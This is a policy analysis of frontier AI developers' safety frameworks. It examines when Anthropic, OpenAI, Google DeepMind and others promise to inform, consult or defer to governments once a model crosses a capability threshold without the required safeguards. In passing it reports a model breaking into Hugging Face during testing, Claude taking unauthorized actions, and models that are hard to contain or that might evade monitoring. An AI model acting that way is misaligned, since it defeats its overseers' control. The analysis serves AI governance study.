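# Telling governments when an AI developer cannot meet its own safeguards

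## Capability thresholds, required safeguards and what happens when safeguards are missing

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each has published a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its strongest models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), the other two adopted broadly similar ones within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to write them.

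Under the frameworks, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer should protect it in a certain way. Sometimes a model has the ability and the developer cannot yet provide the protection. Some developers have said that they would then inform or consult a government. For that to help, someone at the company has to notice the problem and report it, and the officials who receive the report need the legal power to act and enough time to decide.

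### The parts of a framework

A framework starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), now superseded, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines them as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

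To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs evaluations, which test for the dangerous ability itself. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to test models without their safety training because attackers might get around it. It also promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This rule mattered in February 2026, when Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The same tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the question.

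Each threshold has required safeguards, which come in two kinds. Deployment safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring, protect against people who misuse a model through its ordinary interface. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities, because a thief who copies them can run the model without restrictions. Anthropic required both kinds for the weapons threshold, at a grade it called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). ASL-3 security was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target the company.

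The developer judges the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Google considers how well the safeguards resist attack, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what rival models already offer. An internal governance body at Google then decides whether to proceed. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made this decision and then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Google concedes that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis, and at both companies the people who make the final decision work for the developer.

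### What counts as an unresolved crossing

An unresolved crossing exists when a model has reached a capability threshold in its developer's framework but the developer has not put the matching safeguards in place. The model need not have been released or have caused harm, so a model that only the company's own staff can use may qualify. The reason for the gap does not matter either; the developer may be a week from finishing the safeguards or may have no idea how to build them. Under a rule like Anthropic's, doubt about whether the model has crossed the threshold counts as a crossing.

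Some developers' policies also cover models that are close to a threshold. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), so that staff can prepare a response before a model reaches a CCL. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, when a model fell just short of a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training until the stronger safeguards were ready.

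It can be hard to tell whether a developer is near a threshold or over it. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic first told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026 it told them that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. But in a document dated the day before, the company gave its uncertain view that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met it. This case fits the definition above rather poorly, because the company is over the threshold without any particular model being over it.

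Safeguards can also fail after a developer has installed them, for instance when users find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's refusals. Google and Anthropic both planned to monitor models after release and fix the faults they find. Fixing a fault quickly is part of ordinary operation. If engineers cannot fix it, the threshold crossing is unresolved again, because the model no longer has the safeguards it requires.

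A duty to report only harmful incidents would not cover a model that has crossed a capability threshold and still lacks the required safeguards but has not yet hurt anyone. Harmful incidents can also involve models far below every threshold.

### What a developer can do

A developer whose model has crossed a capability threshold without the required safeguards can adopt interim measures, withdraw the model or decline to release it, pause training, lower the requirement, go ahead on the argument that the model adds little to existing risk, or tell a government. It can combine several of these.

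Section 6.2 of Anthropic's version 2.2 shows a strict approach. Take a model that has crossed the weapons threshold while the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready. Anthropic promised to proceed as follows:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler than the full standard but gave the same level of assurance. For a model in use, this might mean blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model on certain subjects, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. For the weights, it might mean storage on an isolated, single-purpose network. The two officers would share their plan with the board and the Trust.
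2. If interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk, Anthropic would take the model out of use and substitute one below the threshold, until it could meet the deployment standard. If the problem lay in security, it would delete the weights.
3. Anthropic would also compare any model still in training with the one that had crossed. If the new model was equally capable or more so, the company would pause training until it had implemented the ASL-3 security standard and established that the standard was sufficient.

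The developer could continue training if it met the security standard, even without the deployment safeguards, presumably because a model in training has no customers who could misuse it.

If Anthropic followed this procedure exactly, no model would be used or stored without adequate protection, and no government would need to be involved. The procedure had two weaknesses. The officers who wanted an interim measure also judged whether it gave "the same level of assurance", and Anthropic wrote the procedure only for ASL-3. The company activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and later described their cost as reasonable, but it had left the higher levels largely undefined, so the strict version of the procedure covered only the upgrade that Anthropic proved able to make.

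Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the original commitment as a promise to pause if adequate mitigations were not ready in time. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company replaced that fixed trigger with more flexible responses, partly because an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December 2026.

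Developers still hold models back. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Soon afterwards, Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

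A developer can also close the gap between its safeguards and its requirements by lowering the requirements. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic considered a scenario in which a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The threshold crossing would then no longer count as unresolved, even though the model and its protections were unchanged.

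Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds, given the models that others already offer. The marginal-risk argument leaves the threshold unchanged but changes the final judgement. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may likewise accept security below its recommended level if that security matches what other developers apply to comparable models. The argument has some merit, because withholding a model protects nobody from an equally dangerous one that is already available. But every developer can make the same argument by citing the others, and then the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. The argument also gives little support for releasing the first model to reach a threshold, because no comparable model is available yet.

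Telling a government does not reduce risk by itself. Its value depends on what officials do next, and a developer can combine it with any of the other courses of action. Google DeepMind promises to share information with authorities. Anthropic promised to notify the US government, and rewrote that promise in 2026.

### Why the safeguards may be out of reach

Even a well-funded company that knows its thresholds in advance may be unable to get some safeguards ready in time. The clearest case is protecting model weights from foreign states. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, which developers now use as a common scale.

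| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop | Where a framework recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Google, with additions ("SL2+"), for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Google, for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress |
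| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in most of their standard operations | Google, for models that can fully automate AI research teams; Anthropic, roughly and for the whole industry, for novel chemical or biological weapons and automated research |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | – |

RAND wrote that SL5 was not possible at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. It did not say this about SL4, the highest level that either company recommends. SL4 is still demanding, since it requires isolated storage of the weights, hardware-enforced limits on data output, and four independent layers of security. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND's work therefore supports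 the view that a company cannot defeat a top-priority state operation alone, but it does not settle how much help a company would need to reach SL4.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. This level is meant to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The standard begins with buildings, hardware and organisation, because a developer cannot add these at short notice. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough, or whether it needs classified contracts, shared government information or new legal authority. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The laboratories do not publish their levels, so this is one expert's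 estimate. If it is about right, a laboratory that trained a model able to automate AI research would be a full level below Google's recommendation, with years of building ahead of it.

Developers need safeguards against the model itself as well as against thieves, and a method for the former may not exist yet. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026) that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also debate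 about keeping future models for internal use only.

Mills's article relies on anonymous sources and names neither a crossed threshold nor a missing safeguard, so it does not establish that a model has crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. It does show staff weighing the choices they would face if that happened. Restricting a model to internal use still leaves risks, because thieves can steal the weights and the model can act on the company's own systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

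Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. He said that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general halt to AI development but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself will judge when the delay should end, and Amodei may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic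 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

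## The difference between informing, consulting and handing over a decision

A promise to involve a government might leave decisions like Anthropic's training delay with the company or hand them to the government.

Suppose a developer's new model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks. The developer is not yet ready to protect the model's weights, but it wants to resume training on Friday. It could involve a government in four ways, listed here by how much control the developer gives up.

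| Act | Who decides | What happens to the model meanwhile | What breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | The developer | Whatever the developer likes; training can resume on Friday | Sending nothing, missing a promised deadline, or leaving out the promised facts |
| Consulting | The developer, after hearing officials | The plan waits until officials have had a fair chance to reply | Deciding first and asking afterwards |
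| Asking permission | An official, because the developer has agreed to wait for one | The plan waits for a yes; silence means no | Going ahead without a yes |
| Being bound | An official, whether or not the developer agrees | Whatever the law or the order lays down | Disobeying, which breaks the law as well as any promise |

A company consults officials if their advice could still change its decision, and only informs them if it could not. If officials advise against a training run on Wednesday, and the company weighs the advice but trains anyway on Friday, it has still consulted them. Outsiders can rarely prove which of the two happened, since both may amount to one letter and one meeting. A promise to consult is therefore much easier to check if it sets a waiting period or requires the company to give written reasons for rejecting advice.

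A developer that promises to wait for a government's permission hands over the decision, but it can take the decision back by deleting the promise from its safety framework, which is the company's own document. An official whose power comes from a statute keeps that power when the company changes its mind. A statute can still restrict the developer less from day to day, depending on the default rule, which fixes what happens to the model until an official decides. A law might let training continue unless an official objects within 30 days, whereas a developer that has promised to ask permission must wait however long the answer takes.

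A developer can also promise to stop on its own without telling anyone. That may be a greater sacrifice than sending any letter to a government, but it gives officials no control, so it doesn't belong on this scale.

### Four cases that are hard to place

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a statement about Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's framework has two main danger levels: High, for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of threat. OpenAI disclosed that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It was also pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its tightened security requirements, so some of that work evidently lacked the protection OpenAI now wanted.

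Any official could read this, and it contained most of what a first notice should contain. But OpenAI addressed it to the public and to the safety and security communities. No agency had a duty to open it, and a public post has to omit details that would help an attacker. A public report therefore counts as informing only if the developer also sends it to a government body. A company that had promised to notify a government but only published a report would have broken its promise, though it would have done far less damage than by staying silent. The reports on misbehaving models that OpenAI began to publish in September 2026 under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* also count as informing only if OpenAI sends them to a government body, even though it counts policymakers among the people it has tried to inform about such behaviour.

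A developer can brief officials privately without telling them that it cannot meet its own safeguards. Suppose it shows them how well its model finds software flaws but does not mention that the weights are poorly guarded. The officials learn that the model has crossed a threshold, and they will probably assume that the safeguards are in place.

Something similar could have happened with the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. An official who knew every test score would not have known that the monitoring was off. A briefing limited to test scores would satisfy a promise to report that a model has crossed a threshold, but not a promise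 to report a risk that the developer has failed to deal with.

Voluntary testing before release is harder to classify. In its August statement OpenAI said that it would work with "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations to test Astra. Testers learn more from examining the model than they would from a letter. The developer has consulted them if it holds the release until they report and takes their findings into account. If it releases on the planned date with the tests half finished, it has only informed them. In either case it is not asking permission unless the testers can refuse, and OpenAI did not promise to wait for their approval. An agency can also establish through capability tests that a model writes working exploits without learning how well the company guards its weights.

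The last case is a notice that arrives after release. It can only inform officials about that release, although the developer may still consult them on whether to withdraw the model. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of published weights that others have downloaded. A promise to notify officials does not protect against late notice if it sets no deadline, because a developer can keep it by writing three months after release.

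### What companies promised at Seoul

Many developers made their first shared promise about governments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 companies that agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments that day, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which is why so many of these frameworks exist.

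Paragraph IV of the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers cases where a company cannot keep risk below its thresholds. Companies are to proceed only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can achieve this. Taken literally, this would settle the matter without any government, since the company would stop. But the company both sets the threshold and assesses the risk. The text also allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they publish their reasons, which leaves room for changes like Anthropic's in February 2026.

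Under paragraph VII, companies should be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". This is a loose promise to inform, because no particular event triggers it, it has no deadline, and the company judges what is appropriate. It arguably covers a missing safeguard, since paragraph VII applies to the implementation of paragraph IV, but this is not explicit in the text.

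In the commitments, "home government" means the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, that is the United States government. Neither California nor Britain qualifies, although the British government helped secure the agreement. A company could still choose to treat either of them as a trusted actor.

Other parts of the text come closer to consulting. Companies should define their thresholds with input from home governments and consider the results of evaluations by those governments, in both cases "as appropriate". Neither provision requires a company to wait for an official's view before going ahead with a model. Under Paragraph VIII, companies should explain how outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks "if at all", so a company could answer that they are not. In the UK government press release, Yoshua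 Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### What the frameworks say about governments

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares different companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By December 2025 it covered twelve companies. The table below leaves out Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and gives the other companies' texts as METR quoted them at that date. The OpenAI row also draws on OpenAI's own documents from 2025 and 2026.

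| Developer | If safeguards fall short | What the text says about governments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Do not deploy at High; halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | Consult US officials on nuclear and radiological risks; report incidents where the law requires it or outreach is "advisable" |
| Meta | Do not release at its "high" level; stop development at "critical" | No promise quoted |
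| Microsoft | Pause development and deployment | No promise quoted |
| Amazon | Do not deploy | No promise quoted |
| xAI | Deploy only within set limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | "May notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat |
| G42 | Restrict deployment; pause development if security is inadequate | Engage with agencies to help shape safety standards |
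| Cohere | The chief scientist decides whether a product is safe | Names government agencies among those to whom its documentation makes it accountable |
| NVIDIA | Pause development "when necessary" | No promise quoted |
| Magic | Delay or pause development in the worst case | No promise quoted |
| Naver | Deploy only if safeguards have proved effective | No promise quoted |

METR's comparison quotes selected passages, so it may omit a sentence about governments that a framework contains. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also signed the Seoul commitments, so the loose promise in paragraph VII applies to them whatever their frameworks contain.

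Even so, most of these companies promise to stop something, but few promise to tell anyone in government that they have stopped or why. Microsoft's promise is among the broadest: to stop both development and deployment until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". Its executive officers or their delegates decide whether a model is fit to deploy, as do senior leaders at Amazon and a leadership team at Meta.

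Meta's procedure shows how such a pause can end without new safeguards. If a model appears to enable a catastrophic attack that would not be possible without it, Meta pauses development while staff look for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe. If they find some, Meta adds the new scenarios to its framework and reassesses the model, perhaps assigning it a lower level of risk. This may be reasonable, since an attacker whose model can design a weapon would still need a laboratory to make it. But an outside reader might want to check that judgement, and nothing in the quoted passages would bring it to an official's attention.

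xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does mention the authorities. If it learns of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, including loss of control of a model, and if it decides that the step is warranted, "we may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies". A company cannot break a promise that says "may". The clause also concerns an event that is about to happen, so an unresolved crossing alone would not trigger it. Elsewhere the framework mentions that xAI works with governmental bodies to identify the steps at which safeguards could block an attacker. That is cooperation on methods, and it does not commit xAI to reporting on any particular model.

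Google DeepMind's promise to share information with authorities and Anthropic's original promise to notify the US government were more useful than any of these as promises to inform. A model's dangerous capabilities would trigger either promise, so officials might hear before anything had gone wrong.

### OpenAI's one promise to consult

OpenAI has two frameworks in force. The older one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets the High and Critical levels. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

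The 2026 document covers reports to authorities in its section on incidents. After an incident, OpenAI checks whether any law requires it to report and whether any other outreach is "advisable", including under voluntary commitments. If residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough mitigation, but the document does not promise to tell a government about the shortfall.

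If a model could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or speed up work on a nuclear one without detection, the *Preparedness Framework* lists OpenAI's response as heightening safeguards and considering further action "in consultation with appropriate US government actors". Of the clauses quoted from the frameworks in the table, only this one goes beyond informing a government about a dangerous model.

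This exception is narrow. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological danger as a "research category", one it studies without having set High and Critical thresholds, and it lists the consultation under "potential response". The clause does not specify which officials OpenAI would approach or whether it would wait for their answer. The exception probably exists because of secrecy. The *Frontier Governance Framework* points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so OpenAI needs the government to understand the risk at all. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, where OpenAI can run its own tests, the comparable rows of the *Preparedness Framework* contain no such clause. They call for OpenAI to halt at Critical, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

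OpenAI applied the cyber rule to Astra. Constantin reports that, besides the pause on inadequately secured work, the company stopped about two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, the first of the company's models to do so, and described the stronger safeguards it required. The framework gave government testers no vote. OpenAI decided both what to pause and which safeguards would be enough, though the testers may well have influenced what happened between the pauses and the confirmation.

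These clauses may not last in their present form. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023 and, in the company's view, no longer fits the systems it is building. Its statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. OpenAI could use the rewrite to extend consultation to cyberattacks or to remove it altogether, without needing anyone's consent.

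None of the ten companies' quoted clauses provides for asking permission. However, OpenAI has called for laws that would bind it. Its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after the Hugging Face incident, urges governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before deployment and to require developers to secure the systems they control. The paper also proposes that governments help set the pace of development, alongside joint action by the companies. It does not commit OpenAI to wait for an official's approval before such laws exist.

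## Google DeepMind's promise to share information with authorities

The promise by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to inform governments is one sentence in section 5.2 of its Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026). It applies if Google assesses that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) "that poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google says it would then "aim to share relevant information" with "appropriate government authorities" where this "will facilitate safety of frontier AI". It does not promise to ask for advice or to wait for a reply.

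### What has to happen before Google sends a notice

The promise applies only if Google itself concludes that a model has reached a CCL. It does not apply if an outside tester, an employee or an official believes this and Google disagrees, or if Google has not yet assessed the model. Google conducts its full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company. It may skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers if an internal body finds that the risk would be acceptable even for a model over the threshold. A few outsiders could therefore be using a model that has reached a CCL before Google has made that finding.

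It is unclear who at Google would decide to write to a government. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google named three councils that might approve its response to a dangerous model, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member objects that the short new governance section leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

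Google's glossary defines residual risk and safety cases, but not "unmitigated" or "material" risk. "Unmitigated" could mean that a model has no safeguards, or that its safeguards are not good enough. A model with half of its required safeguards would pose an unmitigated risk only in the second sense. Every CCL concerns severe harm by definition, yet Google also requires the risk to be large enough to be "material", so it evidently expects that some models over a CCL will not pose a material risk.

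"Overall public safety" clearly covers a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it fits the CCLs for AI research less well. Google worries that a model at those levels, if badly managed, would reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. If the model were stolen, the harm would come indirectly, from whatever the thief built with it. Google could reasonably decide that this does or does not endanger the public.

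Even when all these conditions are met, Google only "aims" to share information. That is firmer than the "may notify" in xAI's framework, but Google sets no deadline, and if it intended to share the information but never did, it would not clearly have broken the promise. The authorities only have to be "appropriate". Google is headquartered in California and its AI laboratory is based in London, so officials in Washington, Sacramento and London could each expect to be told first, and Google could keep the promise by telling any one of them.

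The last condition, that sharing "will facilitate safety", requires Google to predict what officials would do. Google could stay silent if it expected an agency to leak the information. It could also do so if it thought the agency had no power to act, which makes the promise weakest for governments with the least legal power.

### What the notice might contain

Google lists the information that it may share:

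- characteristics of the model that bear on the risk
- evaluation results, such as the design of the tests, their outcomes and any checks of robustness
- plans for mitigation, and how Google expects them to reduce the risk

Google would share this information "where appropriate", subject to confidentiality and security measures and to considerations about proprietary and sensitive information. It may also consider telling other outside organisations.

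The list does not include the current level of security protecting the weights, which safeguard is missing, or whether training is continuing. The closest item is a mitigation plan, but it describes what Google intends to build, so an official would have to infer the present gap from it. Google could add the missing facts, but it could also keep its promise by sharing only test scores and a plan.

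Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google writes that it "may engage" outside parties, including governments, to inform how it develops and deploys models. This is the closest the framework comes to consultation, but it is not tied to a CCL or to any missing safeguard.

### How the clause changed

| Version | Telling governments | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | No promise; Google is "exploring internal policies" on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" | Google would pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests |
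| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | Google aims to share "information" where it will facilitate "the development of safe AI" | Google's response "may involve" a pause |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Google aims to share "relevant information" where it will facilitate "safety of frontier AI" | No mention of a pause; examples of when Google accepts a risk |
| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Same wording as 3.0 | No mention of a pause; the examples become conditions |

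Version 1.0 listed the idea as future work. Google was considering alerting authorities when a model met "evaluation thresholds", the early-warning results that show a CCL may be close, and in some cases sharing its mitigation plans and how well they had worked. Version 2.0 made sharing information a stated aim, but only after a model has reached the CCL and only if the risk is unmitigated. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, repeats the clause almost word for word as an example of working with "partners across society".

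Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 as Google's most comprehensive approach yet to severe AI risks, but its edits to this promise were small. Google can cite the word "relevant" as a reason to leave information out. "Safety of frontier AI" is arguably a little wider than "the development of safe AI", because it more naturally covers protecting an existing model.

Google's commitments about the model itself changed more. In version 1.0 it wrote that it "would" pause or add protocols, and in version 2.0 that it might pause. From version 3.0 onwards it dropped the sentence, and with it the explicit mention of pausing development. Google still promises not to release a model until an internal body has accepted the risk, so in practice there is still a pause before release.

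Version 3.1 kept the wording of the disclosure clause but changed what it covers. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One TCL describes a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google had used nearly the same definition for a CCL in version 2.0 and for a CCL it called illustrative in version 3.0. Because section 5.2 mentions only CCLs, the promise no longer covers a model that reaches this level. Version 3.0 had earlier expanded the clause's coverage by adding a CCL for harmful manipulation.

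Version 3.1 appears to be the latest. Google DeepMind listed nothing newer on its framework page in July 2026, and its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, then the company's most powerful model, still assesses the model against TCLs.

### How Google can accept the risk instead

Google sets out in section 1.3.5 when it will accept the risk of a model that has reached a CCL. Section 5.2 does not refer to these rules, but they largely determine whether Google will ever have to notify authorities. Once Google has formally judged a risk acceptable, it can hardly call that risk unmitigated and material.

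The rules ask about deployment safeguards and about security. Whether Google requires deployment safeguards depends on the kind of CCL and on what it wants to do with the model:

| Planned use | CCL for misuse, such as weapons or cyberattacks | CCL for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Further development | Not required | Not required |
| Ordinary internal use | Not required | Not required |
| High-risk internal use | Not required | Required |
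| Release outside Google | Required | Required |

High-risk internal use includes building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. The exemptions make some sense for misuse, because a criminal cannot send requests to a model that only Google's staff can reach. They make less sense for a model that might itself cause harm. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before any release.

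Security matters in every row of the table. Google can satisfy the security part of the rules by reaching the recommended security level or by "otherwise" assessing that the security in place is adequate. Its example of adequate security is protection that matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

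In version 3.0, Google introduced these rules with the words "if, for example", which left room for other grounds for acceptance. Version 3.1 deletes "for example", so a model now has to meet the listed conditions. This tightens the rules modestly, since Google can still satisfy the security condition by judging its own security adequate.

### A worked example: a model that automates AI research

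Google's highest CCL for AI research is "ML R&D automation level 1" (ML R&D is machine learning research and development). A model reaches it if it could take over all the work of any Google team working to make AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost. For such a model, Google recommends SL4, the RAND level meant to protect against leading state-sponsored attackers. Suppose Google has trained one but has only SL3 in place.

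1. **Has the model reached the CCL?** Google may draw on evaluations and on what it knows about its own research. It might find that one team still depends on people, or that the model does the work at several times the cost of the staff. In either case the model has not reached automation level 1. It may still have reached the lower CCL for substantially accelerating AI progress, but Google recommends SL3 for that, which it has. No notice is due.
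2. **Is the security adequate?** Suppose Google finds that the model has reached the CCL. SL3 is below the recommendation, so Google looks at what other developers do. If a rival has a comparable model and guards it at SL3 or worse, Google can judge its own security adequate. If no rival has such a model, that comparison is unavailable, but it is only an example, and Google could still find its existing protection adequate on other grounds.
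3. **Are deployment safeguards needed?** They are not if Google only wants to train the model further. If it wants the model to do the work of its research teams, this is high-risk internal use. Staff then have to write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level, and an internal body has to approve the assessment.
4. **Does Google accept the risk?** If it has found the security adequate and, where needed, the safety case convincing, the model poses an acceptable risk under section 1.3.5. Google can go on developing it with protection a full level below its own recommendation.
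5. **Does it tell a government?** On the natural reading, no. Google has accepted the risk, so it has not assessed that an unmitigated and material one exists.

The decisive step is Google's judgement about security, which outsiders could not check. Google would be comparing itself with rivals whose security levels are unpublished, and an official would know even less than Google. Google's own level is also partly a matter of judgement, because Google adopts the goals and principles behind RAND's levels but not the concrete measures that RAND lists as benchmarks. RAND did not intend those measures as a compliance standard.

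On a stricter reading of section 5.2, the risk might be called "unmitigated" in the ordinary sense while Google trains the model further without deployment safeguards, even if an internal body has accepted it. Google would still have to find the risk material to public safety, and it would be odd for the company to find that about a risk it had just called acceptable.

Google's commitment to notify authorities would apply only if it judged the risk unacceptable. Its security staff might find, for example, that a state-sponsored group had already gained access to part of its network, and that SL3 could not protect the weights regardless of what rivals were doing. If Google also concluded that theft of the model would endanger the public and that telling officials would help, it would aim to share what it knew. Google might also judge the risk unacceptable because the safety case failed, for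 example if the model evaded monitoring in tests.

Even then, Google might solve the problem before it told anyone. If it moved the weights to an isolated network and stopped using the model, it could argue that it had mitigated the risk, which would remove the reason for a notice. That might well be the safest thing to do, but officials would not learn that Google had built a system able to replace its AI researchers and had been unable to protect it.

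### Google's record so far

Google has reported models that reached an alert threshold, a warning line slightly below a CCL. The clearest case is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026). According to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that annotates companies' published documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyberattacks than Gemini 3 Pro. Both models had reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the CCL, and Google continued to apply mitigations.

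These results did not trigger the disclosure clause, which applies only once a model reaches the CCL. They probably would have prompted an alert under an idea Google floated in 2024, which was to alert outside bodies when a model met its evaluation thresholds. Reaching an alert threshold instead triggers an analysis and a response plan inside Google. If the company decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may consist of updating the threshold.

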